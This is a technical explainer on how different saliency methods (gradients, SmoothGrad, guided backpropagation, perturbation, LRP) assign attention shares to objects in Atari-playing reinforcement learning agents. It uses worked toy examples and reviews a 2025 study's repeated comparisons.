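# How the choice of saliency method changes the attention profile of a reinforcement learning agent

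## Saliency maps, agents and attention profiles

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it matters to the network's output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, where a bright patch over a dog's face suggests that the classifier used the face. For a game-playing agent, the map is laid over a screenshot, and the bright patch may cover the ball, a paddle or the displayed score. Adding up the scores for each object gives an attention profile, which is a short list of percentages such as 60% ball, 30% paddle and 10% bricks. Researchers can compute the scores with many different procedures, called saliency methods, and two methods can give different percentages for the same agent. They therefore have to choose a method, usually with no correct answer to check the choice against.

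### The agent and its outputs

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards. At each step it receives a state (or an observation, if it sees only part of the state), picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Training increases the agent's expected return, which is the sum of its rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions of what the agent computes. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. A state value V(s) estimates the return from s onwards under that policy, and a Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy.

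Most experiments with saliency maps on agents use games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the other misses. In Breakout, a single paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick knocked out scores points. The agent gets the screen as pixels. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), each observation is a stack of the last four greyscale frames at 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Stacking the frames shows where the ball is going, which a single frame cannot. Three convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, feed a layer of 512 units, which feeds the output.

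What the output consists of depends on the learning algorithm. Four come up again and again:

- A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns a policy and a state value together, and makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the value estimate had predicted.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also learns both, but limits how far one update can move the policy.
- DQN (deep Q-network) learns a Q-value for each action, replaying stored past experience as it trains, and normally plays the action with the highest value.
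- QR-DQN (quantile regression DQN) learns a spread of possible returns for each action, as a set of quantiles, where DQN learns only the average.

A saliency map is computed for a particular output, so an agent with a policy and a value has at least two. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) drew both for each frame and found that the regions most salient for the policy were in general very different from those for the value. Beylier and colleagues wanted to compare all four algorithms, whose outputs differ, so they computed the profiles at the 512-unit layer that all their Atari networks have directly before the output.

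### From heatmaps to numbers

The 2018 work by Greydanus and colleagues illustrates how researchers first used these maps. They blurred a small region of the current frame, measured how much the policy or the value changed, and repeated this across the frame. They trained strong agents on Pong, Breakout and SpaceInvaders, made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each, and noted whatever stood out when they watched them. In Breakout, strong agents are known to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. In the videos, the value map suddenly lit up at the far left of the bricks and stayed lit for the next 70 frames, which the researchers interpreted as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

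Readings like this are hard to check because the viewer picks the moments and supplies the interpretation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveys claims that researchers have made about agents based on saliency maps. One is that a Breakout agent places "trip-wires" on the screen and moves when the ball crosses one. Another is that a Seaquest agent's attention concentrates on the oxygen bar as oxygen runs low, after which the submarine surfaces. Some of the surveyed claims may well be true, but Beylier and colleagues, citing the survey, report that experiments had verified only 7% of them.

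Measuring the maps makes the analysis repeatable, though it doesn't make the underlying scores any more correct. Two researchers with the same frames, labels and method will get the same profile, whereas two people watching the same video may interpret it differently. Beylier and colleagues credit Lapuschkin and colleagues with tracking, in 2019, how much relevance a DQN agent's maps placed on objects in Breakout during training, and Guo and colleagues with a statistical comparison of agents' maps and human gaze in 2021. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf computed object-level numbers for A2C agents on three variants of Pong, using 150 labelled inputs, and tracked them through training. The 2025 paper extended this to four algorithms, four Atari games and two simulated motor tasks, and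 repeated its key results with other saliency methods.

### Computing a profile

The general profile needs a set of inputs X, a label saying which pixels belong to which object, and a saliency score S for every pixel. For an object o covering the pixels P(o), add up the scores on those pixels and average over the inputs:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \; \sum_{p \in P(o)} S_p(x)$$

Dividing h(o) by the total over all objects gives the object's share. Some methods produce negative scores, which would make nonsense of percentages, so for their gradient and perturbation maps Beylier and colleagues first took absolute values and normalised the result. (Their main version, the h-profile, has an extra step through the 512-unit layer.)

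Suppose the averaged sums for a Breakout agent are 6 for the ball, 3 for the paddle, 1 for the bricks and 15 for the background, which is every pixel outside the named objects.

| | Saliency sum | Share among objects | Share with background counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 6 | 60% | 24% |
| Paddle | 3 | 30% | 12% |
| Bricks | 1 | 10% | 4% |
| Background | 15 | – | 60% |

Both columns of percentages are calculated correctly from the same map. But three fifths of the saliency in this example lies on empty screen, so "the ball gets 60%" could be misread as meaning that the ball accounts for most of what the agent uses. Leaving out the background can also hide a difference between methods. If a second method gave sums of 12, 6, 2 and 5, the object shares would again be 60, 30 and 10%, but the background share would be 20% instead of 60%. In Beylier and colleagues' version of Pong, three of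 the four methods they tried put more than 60% of the saliency on the background.

The inner sum is another choice that affects the profile. The 2025 profile adds up an object's scores, but the 2024 metric averaged them over the object's non-zero pixels. If the ball in the example covers 4 pixels, the paddle 12 and the bricks 400, all with non-zero scores, averaging gives the ball about 86%, the paddle 14% and the bricks well under 1%. A sum favours large objects because faint scores add up over many pixels, while an average favours small objects with high scores. A profile can therefore change a good deal even when the saliency method stays the same, so a comparison of methods is only fair if this step is fixed.

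The attention profile also depends on the inputs. Beylier and colleagues used 50 inputs per game, drawn from the play of trained and untrained A2C agents. For their main comparisons, they kept the same 50 for every agent and every stage of training, so any change in the profile must come from the network. They accepted an input only if every object was present and none overlapped. The averaged profile therefore excludes, for example, moments in Space Invaders when no shot is in the air.

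### What "attention" means here

Attention in a profile means only measured input importance, not gaze. Guo and colleagues found that the maps of PPO agents became more similar to human gaze patterns during training, but this compared two separate measurements, and the result could have been the opposite.

An attention profile is also different from the output of an attention layer, a component that some networks contain for weighting parts of their input. The two are easy to confuse because, as Saulières notes, researchers also call saliency maps "attention maps". Of the 32 works on saliency maps for agents in his survey, 15 get the map from an attention mechanism, 10 from perturbing the input and 7 from gradients. An attention layer's weights show where the network let information through at one stage, but later layers may not use all of it. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning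 Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) checked the weights of an agent with such a layer by running the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues on the same agent. They reported that the two maps corresponded well, which is reassuring about that agent. The agents in Beylier and colleagues' Atari experiments have no attention layer, but one can still compute their attention profiles.

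### Three questions, and why the last is hard

The choice of saliency method raises three separate questions. The first is whether methods differ, which can be tested by running them on the same agent and comparing the numbers. The second is whether the difference changes a conclusion. Suppose one method puts 60% of agent A's saliency on the bricks and 20% of agent B's, while a second puts 45% and 30% there. Both methods support the conclusion that A relies on the bricks more than B, but only the first supports the conclusion that A relies mostly on the bricks. The third question is whether any method can be shown to be right, which is difficult because the correct map is normally unknown.

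Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "correct". An explanation can be correct about the data, by identifying the features that determine the right answer, or about the model, by identifying the features that influence its output, whether or not they should. In Pong, the rules of the game establish that the ball matters to the right answer. But a saliency map is supposed to be correct about the model, and the agent may have learned to rely on unexpected features.

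A saliency map that looks sensible proves little. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) call scoring maps against human expectation a confirmation bias. Surprising maps are no easier to judge. When Greydanus and colleagues examined their Pong agent preparing a winning shot, the saliency was on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the approaching ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's fully predictable motion and had overfitted to its opponent. That may be right, but the map alone cannot establish it. The agent had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurred only the current one, so an agent that followed the ball closely through its memory might produce much the same map.

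The obvious solution is to remove an object and measure how much the output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define true importance this way, as the output on the full input minus the output with the component removed. They add that real data seldom allows a clean removal, because something has to fill the gap, and the filling may create artefacts or an input unlike anything in training. (Blacking out the whole wall in Breakout produces a screen that the agent has rarely if ever seen.) Their solution is to build synthetic data whose parts can be removed without leaving a trace.

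Even if objects could be removed cleanly, their percentages of attention would be hard to define when they carry the same information. In the Pong variants of Beylier and colleagues, the program makes the opponent's paddle follow the height of the first ball, so an agent could read that height from either object. Erasing one may barely change the output because the other remains, while erasing both may make play collapse. Reasonable definitions could give each object half the attention, give both none, or give all of it to the one the network weights more. Full access to the network's weights would not settle which definition to use.

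Agreement among saliency methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods may share a fault. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The first group of networks clearly used the watermark, since their score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the animal. Yet all five saliency methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Whether a test picture contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance assigned to the watermarked area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

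The maps were not necessarily false, because the watermark somewhat affected even the networks trained without it, which did slightly worse when it appeared (0.87 against 0.90). Still, all five methods produced similar maps that barely distinguished networks that behave very differently. The experiment used image classifiers, but the same concern applies to Atari, where the objects are mostly sharp-edged shapes on a flat background and a plain edge detector would also find the ball.

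Researchers sometimes know part of what an agent relies on because they planted it. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most likely move, then trained one set of agents to predict the expert's moves with these hints available. A control set got random values in the same pixels. Both sets played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, however, the hint pixels stood out in the saliency maps of the agents that had real hints. This is decent evidence that the method can find a region that matters. It doesn't establish whether that region should have received 40% or 80% of the saliency, and in some frames the same agents' maps also marked the ball.

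## What each saliency method measures

Saliency methods compute different quantities, so they can disagree about an agent even when each of them works as intended. A made-up agent with three inputs is enough to show this. Suppose its output is

$$y = 3 \cdot \text{ball} + 1 \cdot \text{paddle} + 0.5 \cdot \text{bricks}$$

where each input is the brightness of one object, from 0 to 1. In the current frame the ball is dim, at 0.2, while the paddle and the bricks are at 1, so y = 0.6 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.1. There is nothing else to know about this agent. The methods still give it four different attention profiles, and they don't agree on which object comes first.

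| Method | Scores (ball, paddle, bricks) | Shares (ball, paddle, bricks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 3, 1, 0.5 | 67, 22, 11% |
| SmoothGrad | 3, 1, 0.5 | 67, 22, 11% |
| Guided backpropagation | 3, 1, 0.5 | 67, 22, 11% |
| Perturbation, each input set to zero | 0.18, 0.5, 0.125 | 22, 62, 16% |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.6, 1, 0.5 | 29, 48, 24% |
| LRP, w² rule | 1.84, 0.20, 0.05 | 88, 10, 2% |

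### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency needs one observation, the trained network and a choice of output. The score of feature i is the derivative of the output with respect to that feature:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives the whole map in a single backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to produce maps for image classifiers. The gradient can be positive for a bright ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright background, which is another reason to take absolute values before computing a profile.

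*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) points out that the gradient of a linear function is just its weight vector. The example agent's scores are therefore 3, 1 and 0.5 in every frame, and the ball would get 67% even in a frame without a ball. In a real network the gradient does vary from frame to frame, but it still measures sensitivity to a change, not what the object is contributing now. An empty patch of screen can score highly if the agent would react to a bright dot appearing there. This may partly explain why so much gradient saliency lands on the background in Pong.

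The scores also depend on units. If the ball's brightness ran from 0 to 10, an agent with exactly the same behaviour would have a weight of 0.3 on the ball, and the ball's share would fall from 67% to 17%. This problem arises when a profile mixes pixels with joint angles and forces, but not when it compares only pixels on one grey scale. Joint angles and forces are among the inputs in the simulated motor tasks of Beylier and colleagues.

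A more familiar problem is saturation, where a feature has a large effect overall but a tiny derivative at the current input. Suppose the ball's term rises steeply to 0.6 as its brightness goes from 0 to 0.1, and then stays at 0.6. At a brightness of 0.2 the output is still 2.1, and erasing the ball would still lower it by 0.6. But making the ball slightly brighter or dimmer would not change the output, so the gradient is zero and the profile becomes 0% ball, 67% paddle and 33% bricks.

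### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of image classifiers tend to be speckled, with high scores on pixels that look randomly chosen. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the derivative itself fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They took one image and changed it gradually, by an amount too small for a person to see. The classifier's answer stayed correct all the way, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly relative to the largest derivative in the map. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input several times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

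$$S_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big(x + \varepsilon_n\Big), \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad therefore measures the average sensitivity of the output over a neighbourhood of the input, where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Beylier and colleagues used N = 20 copies and σ = 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 10% noise, the lower end of the 10–20% range that Smilkov and colleagues found to work well for their classifier. Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by looking at the maps, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies, so an average of 20 may still contain some randomness that more copies would remove.

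The example agent has the same slope everywhere, so averaging changes nothing and the profile stays at 67, 22 and 11%. With the saturated ball, averaging restores some of the ball's saliency, because the output still responds to the ball in noisy copies where it is dimmer than 0.1. At σ = 0.1, this is true of about one copy in six, and the amount of saliency restored depends on σ.

Smoother maps are not necessarily more accurate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the averaged gradient estimates the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noisy inputs. This smoothed function is better to study if the fluctuations in the original gradient are meaningless, but if the network uses those scattered pixels, smoothing hides that. Smilkov and colleagues said they could not tell in advance which was the case, and *Training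 Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as uncertain.

The exact relationship also requires keeping the gradients' signs until after averaging. Gradients of +2 and −2 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 2, so two implementations of SmoothGrad can give the same pixel very different scores. According to their formulas, Beylier and colleagues averaged first and then took absolute values.

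### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, changes how the gradient passes back through ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets the two rules side by side. If z is the unit's input and R is the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal sent further down is

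$$\text{gradient: } \mathbb{1}[z > 0] \cdot R \qquad\qquad \text{guided: } \mathbb{1}[z > 0] \cdot \max(0, R)$$

The ordinary gradient stops at units that were switched off. To keep only the features that push the output up, guided backpropagation also stops wherever the signal is negative, meaning that more activity in the unit would lower the output. The result is no longer the derivative of any particular function, and *Striving for Simplicity* itself calls it an "imputed version" of the gradient.

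The example formula has no ReLU units, so here guided backpropagation gives the gradient's profile. But one can build the same agent with two of them:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(3 \cdot \text{ball} + \text{paddle} + \text{bricks}), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0.5 \cdot \text{bricks}), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Since brightness is never negative, this network has the same output as the original in every possible frame, and its gradient is still 3, 1 and 0.5. But guided backpropagation discards the negative signal at h₂, which leaves scores of 3, 1 and 1 and a profile of 60, 20 and 20%. The bricks' share nearly doubles, even though the agent would play every game identically. The new profile arguably describes the network's wiring, but it does not measure how much the output depends on the bricks.

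Guided backpropagation is popular because its maps are sharp. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye and found that it gave the sharpest maps of the four methods they compared, but was prone to fail on images with a uniform background, which is a concern for Atari games. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* argues that the method essentially recovers part of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, see no clear sense in which its maps are better than plain gradient maps, but they defend it against the charge that it ignores what the network has learned. The randomisation test is central to that dispute. Beylier and colleagues did not use guided backpropagation for their profiles.

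### Perturbation saliency

A perturbation method changes part of the input, runs the network again and records how much the output has moved. It needs no derivatives, but it does need a decision about what to put in place of the original pixels. Greydanus and colleagues rejected the simplest choice, a grey patch, because a patch adds edges and colour of its own. (A grey square might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant.) Their local blur works as follows:

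1. Make a blurred copy A of the whole current frame I, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
2. Choose a location (i, j) and make a mask M that is strongest there and fades out with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Mix the two images, so that the frame is blurred around (i, j) and unchanged far away: I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M.
4. Feed the mixed frame to the network, with all earlier frames left as they were, and compute half the squared change in the response.

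For the policy, the score is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where π_u stands for the logits, the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities at its last step. Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from logits than from the probabilities. Saturation may be part of the reason, because the probability of an action that the agent is already almost certain to take can hardly rise. To save time, they scored only every fifth pixel in each direction and filled in the rest, which still means 256 blurred versions of each 80 × 80 frame.

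"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" argues that blurring part of the screen has a more natural meaning than the gradient, because a blur makes the agent less certain of where things are. The gradient may point towards changes that make no physical sense in the game, such as faint speckles across the screen.

The example has nothing to blur, so we use the simplest perturbation, which sets one input at a time to zero. The output falls by 0.6 without the ball, by 1 without the paddle and by 0.5 without the bricks. Half the squares of these numbers are 0.18, 0.5 and 0.125, which gives 22% ball, 62% paddle and 16% bricks. Without squaring, the shares would be 29%, 48% and 24%, so squaring alone adds 14 points to the paddle's share by exaggerating the largest change.

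The reference value matters even more. Suppose a researcher replaces each input with 0.5, a medium grey, reasoning that zero is an extreme value. The ball's brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which raises the output by 0.9. Dimming the paddle lowers the output by 0.5, and dimming the bricks lowers it by 0.25. Scoring each object by half its squared change in output now gives 72% ball, 22% paddle and 6% bricks. The top object has switched from the paddle to the ball, although the agent, the frame and the score formula are unchanged.

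Blurring has the same problem, because it also compares the original frame with a reference, the blurred frame. Blurring turns a small ball into a faint smudge but barely changes the inside of a large, evenly coloured object. A local blur therefore measures how much the agent relies on an object's exact position and outline, and it can give a low score to a large object whose presence matters a great deal.

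The blur also affects pixels around the one being scored. The mask still has about 60% of its peak strength five pixels from its centre, so blurring an empty spot near the ball also blurs the ball, and the effect counts toward the empty spot's score. On a frame of 84 × 84 pixels, this could account for a good part of the background's share.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to break down a classifier's output into the contributions of single pixels. The idea comes from linear models, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* explains. There, feature i contributes its weight times its value, w_i x_i, and the contributions add up to the output (apart from any constant term). LRP extends this to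 a network by starting from the output and sharing it out among the units of the layer below, then sharing out each of those amounts in turn until it reaches the input. The amount that a unit holds is its relevance. The general formula is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

where unit j lies in the upper layer, unit i in the lower one, and q_ij determines how much of j's relevance goes to i. The fractions for each j add up to 1, so the total stays constant from layer to layer. LRP thus measures how much of the current output each pixel accounts for, given a rule for q.

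The αβ-rule uses the contributions a_i w_ij, where a_i is the activity of the lower unit and w_ij is the weight between the two. It shares out positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive part by α and the negative part by β:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^-} \right) R_j$$

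For the games, Beylier and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. For the motor tasks, where inputs and activities can be negative, they used α = 2 and β = 1. In the example all contributions are positive, so setting α = 1 and β = 0 divides the output of 2.1 into 0.6, 1 and 0.5, or 29, 48 and 24%.

In the first layer of every network they switched to the w² rule, which sets q_ij to the squared weight and leaves the pixel's value out of the calculation:

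$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2} R_j$$

A rule based on contributions assigns no relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same side effect in methods that multiply gradients by the input, which can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black is coded as 0. The w² rule can highlight the ball, but it assigns relevance to pixels based on their weights, regardless of what they show. In the example, the squared weights are 9, 1 and 0.25, and the shares become 88, 10 and 2%. As with the gradient, the ball would keep its share if it were invisible, and changing its units would change the profile.

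Both sets of scores add up to 2.1, so keeping the total constant does not help in choosing between the rules. It also does not guarantee that an object with a high score has any effect on the output. If the weight in h₂ is raised from 0.5 to 1 in the two-unit network from the guided backpropagation example, the bricks raise h₁ and h₂ by the same amount. The two cancel, and the output no longer depends on the bricks. The αβ-rule with β = 0 leaves out h₂, because its contribution is negative, and assigns all the relevance to h₁. The bricks end up with 38% of the relevance, whereas the gradient and the perturbation score would both give them exactly zero. Sarpong and Commey note that an irrelevant feature can receive a non-zero score under some LRP rules.

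The name "LRP" therefore does not fully specify a method. Researchers often use several rules in one network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers and the ε-rule in the final layer. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Sarpong and Commey report that LRP reduces to the gradient times the input when the ε-rule is used in every layer of a ReLU network without constant terms. In the two-unit version of the original agent, the gradient times the input gives the bricks 24%, while the αβ-rule with β = 0 gives them 38%.

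### Disagreeing without being wrong

In the table, the two LRP rules are 59 percentage points apart on the ball, and each is closer to a method from another family. The w² rule is 21 points from the gradient, since both depend only on the weights. The αβ-rule is 6 points from the perturbation score, since both depend on what the object adds to the output in this frame. Whether methods use backward passes or repeated forward passes is therefore a poor guide to which of them will agree.

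All the profiles in the table are correct. A small change in brightness affects the output more when it is made to the ball than to the paddle, but erasing the paddle affects the output more than erasing the ball. The first fact is useful for predicting the effect of screen flicker, and the second for predicting the effect of removing objects from the game. The claim "the agent attends mostly to the ball" could refer to either effect, so it is neither true nor false until someone specifies the saliency method and its settings.

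The example is unusually simple because its inputs act separately. Sarpong and Commey consider an output that is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. They use integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. When the reference is (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. When it is (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit because only that input changes. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the reference input.

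Holding all these choices fixed is hard in practice. Beylier and colleagues applied all their methods at the 512-unit layer, but each method uses the layer differently. For the h-profile, they first run LRP from the output to find each unit's relevance, and keep the smallest set of units that holds at least 90% of the total. They then run LRP from each of those units to the pixels and weight the resulting maps by the units' relevance. Their perturbation method sums the squared changes in the units without weighting them. If some units respond strongly to the displayed score but do not affect the output, the displayed score will receive saliency from those units in the perturbation profile but little or none in the h-profile. The gradient method produces 512 derivatives per pixel, and their formula does not specify how to combine them into one number. A difference between two of their profiles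 can therefore come from the saliency method or from how it treats this layer.

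## What changes when the method is swapped on the same agents

Trained agents are a fairer test of how much saliency methods disagree than made-up agents, whose designers can create as much disagreement as they like. Beylier and colleagues (November 2025, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) computed their main results with LRP, then repeated many of them with gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency. Most of their claims about differences between agents held up under the other methods, but the percentages often changed a good deal.

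### The repeated experiments

The largest comparison used Custom Pong, a version of the game written for the study. The baseline version has one ball. The distractor version adds a second ball that earns no reward, and the dual version also rewards the agent for hitting the second ball. Fifty A2C agents were trained on each version, and their profiles were computed with all four methods. Under LRP, agents from the distractor version had more saliency on the first ball, and agents from the dual version had more on the second. The other three methods gave the same order, though less distinctly.

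The percentages agreed much less well. LRP put a larger share of the saliency on the objects than the other three methods, which left more than 60% on the background. Those three also gave more weight to the agent's displayed score than LRP did.

In Breakout, LRP saliency initially moved from the bricks and the displayed score towards the ball and the paddle under all four learning algorithms, before the agents played noticeably better. Later, saliency returned to the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents, ending at about 60% there, against about 20% for A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues repeated this analysis with five agents per algorithm and found under all four saliency methods that saliency concentrated much more on the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents. But SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share in PPO and A2C agents than the other methods did. In Space Invaders, too, saliency changed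 similarly over training under every method, but the percentages differed.

In the third and much smaller comparison, a simulated arm driven by 26 muscles had to press one of four coloured buttons. Under LRP, agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009). Because training takes several days, Beylier and colleagues repeated only this result, and only with gradient saliency. The average difference was in the same direction, but they report p > 0.01 and call the test inconclusive.

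| Kind of finding | Result with LRP | Result with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute share | Custom Pong: a larger part of the saliency on objects | Changed: over 60% on the background with all three |
| Absolute share | Breakout: about 20% on bricks for A2C and PPO | Changed: higher with SmoothGrad |
| Rank order | Custom Pong: first ball ahead in the distractor version, second ball ahead in the dual version | Survived with all three, less distinctly |
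| Direction over training | Breakout and Space Invaders: similar early changes across algorithms | Broadly survived with all three |
| Difference between groups | Breakout: more on bricks for DQN and QR-DQN than for A2C and PPO | Survived with all three |
| Difference between groups | Button task: more on buttons after training with moving buttons | Same direction with the gradient, but inconclusive |

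The order of the two balls is a favourable case for rank order, because the balls look much alike and a method is unlikely to favour either. Ranking a ball against a displayed score is riskier, because the score's share rose under three methods and its rank could change even if the order of the balls did not.

Some results come from LRP alone. In Custom Pong, saliency settled first on the displayed scores, then the balls, the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own paddle. The repeats in Custom Pong used trained agents, so they did not test this sequence. Its first step is also in question because the methods give different weights to the agent's score. Also with LRP alone, enlarging the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn, raised the bricks' share of saliency from roughly 25% to 60%, with three agents per setting.

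The Atari comparison also may not have used the same agents throughout. Beylier and colleagues write that they trained five agents per algorithm and game "for each method", which could mean that each saliency method had its own five agents. If so, a difference between two methods might partly be a difference between agents. This is probably a small problem. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained five PPO agents on each of six Atari games, changing only the random seed, and compared their perturbation maps. The average correlation between two agents' maps of the same frame was 0.924. They did not make this comparison for DQN agents or the other saliency methods, but the result makes it less likely that chance differences in training produced a large gap between methods.

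### Why differences between agents hold up better

A method's bias toward some kinds of object affects every agent, so much of it can cancel out when a researcher compares agents on the same frames. Suppose bricks truly make up 60% of a DQN agent's attention profile and 20% of a PPO agent's, and the method triples every score on the bricks. The measured shares become 82% and 43%. The DQN agent's share is still about 40 points higher, but the bricks are no longer a minor part of the PPO agent's profile.

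A method's bias may not cancel out when two agents are compared, even if the method treats both alike. Suppose agent A has 40% of its saliency on the bricks and 60% on the ball, while agent B has 30% on the bricks and 70% on the paddle. Switching to a method that triples scores on the ball lowers A's brick share to 18% and leaves B's at 30%, which reverses the comparison. The raw scores on the bricks have not changed, so the reversal comes from dividing by the total. Reporting raw scores beside the shares would reveal this, provided the two agents' scores are on a common scale.

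A saliency method's bias does not cancel out in comparisons between agents if it affects some agents more than others. The SmoothGrad result in Breakout may be an example, because Beylier and colleagues describe the increase in saliency on the bricks only for PPO and A2C agents. They suggest that SmoothGrad's noisier maps let saliency from the ball or the displayed score spread into the brick region, and that averaging then amplifies it.

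The size of the brick wall could also contribute. Suppose a sharp map gives the ball 50 points, the paddle 30 and the bricks 20, and a second method adds 240 points spread evenly over the screen. If the bricks cover 15% of the screen, they receive 36 of the new points, while the ball and paddle together receive less than one. The background then has about 60% of the total saliency, and the bricks' share of the saliency on objects rises from 20% to 41%.

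A weakness of this explanation is that only SmoothGrad stood out in Breakout. Gradient and perturbation maps were also diffuse in Custom Pong, so one would expect them to favour the bricks in Breakout too. These maps may have been less diffuse in Breakout, but Beylier and colleagues do not report the background's share there. SmoothGrad also adds noise to the frames, and A2C and PPO agents may react to noise on the bricks even if they make little use of the bricks in clean frames. Profiles computed at several noise levels would help separate these possibilities.

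### More than the method changed

Only the LRP profile selects and weights the units of the 512-unit layer, and this could account for part of the disagreement. Its formula is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k^{\text{out}}(x)\sum_{p \in P(o)} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here R_k^out is the relevance of unit k to the output, R_p^(k) is the relevance of pixel p to that unit, and S is the set of selected units, which together hold at least q = 90% of the relevance. For the other three methods, Beylier and colleagues add up each object's pixel scores for the whole layer.

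A hypothetical layer with three units shows how much this can matter. The units hold 70%, 22% and 8% of the relevance to the output. The first unit's map is 80% ball and 20% paddle, the second's is all paddle, and the third's is all displayed score.

| How the units are combined | Ball | Paddle | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by relevance, q = 90% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Weighted by relevance, all units kept | 56% | 36% | 8% |
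| All units weighted equally | 27% | 40% | 33% |

Every row uses the same three maps, so a third of the profile can move to the displayed score even when the saliency method stays the same. The real comparison differed in the same direction, as the three methods that do not weight the units put more weight on the agent's score.

Beylier and colleagues offer another explanation for the extra saliency on the score. The three methods give blurrier maps, so saliency that belongs to the agent's paddle may spread onto the displayed score when the paddle is near the top wall. Splitting the frames by paddle height could test this. If the extra saliency remains when the paddle is at the bottom, this spread cannot be the main cause.

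The value estimate might also explain the extra saliency. In an A2C agent, the 512 units feed both the policy and the value. Beylier and colleagues describe LRP as starting from the agent's policy, so it may give little weight to units that serve only the value. The other three methods would include those units in full. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott and colleagues blurred parts of a Ms. Pac-Man frame and found that the value of an agent without an attention layer depended mostly on the displayed score. If the same is true in Custom Pong, the extra saliency could reflect something the network really uses.

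Separating these effects would take two more profiles of the same agents. One would use LRP without selecting or weighting units, and the other would compute a gradient map for each unit and combine the maps using LRP's weights. If most of the disagreement about the score disappeared, it would have come from the formula.

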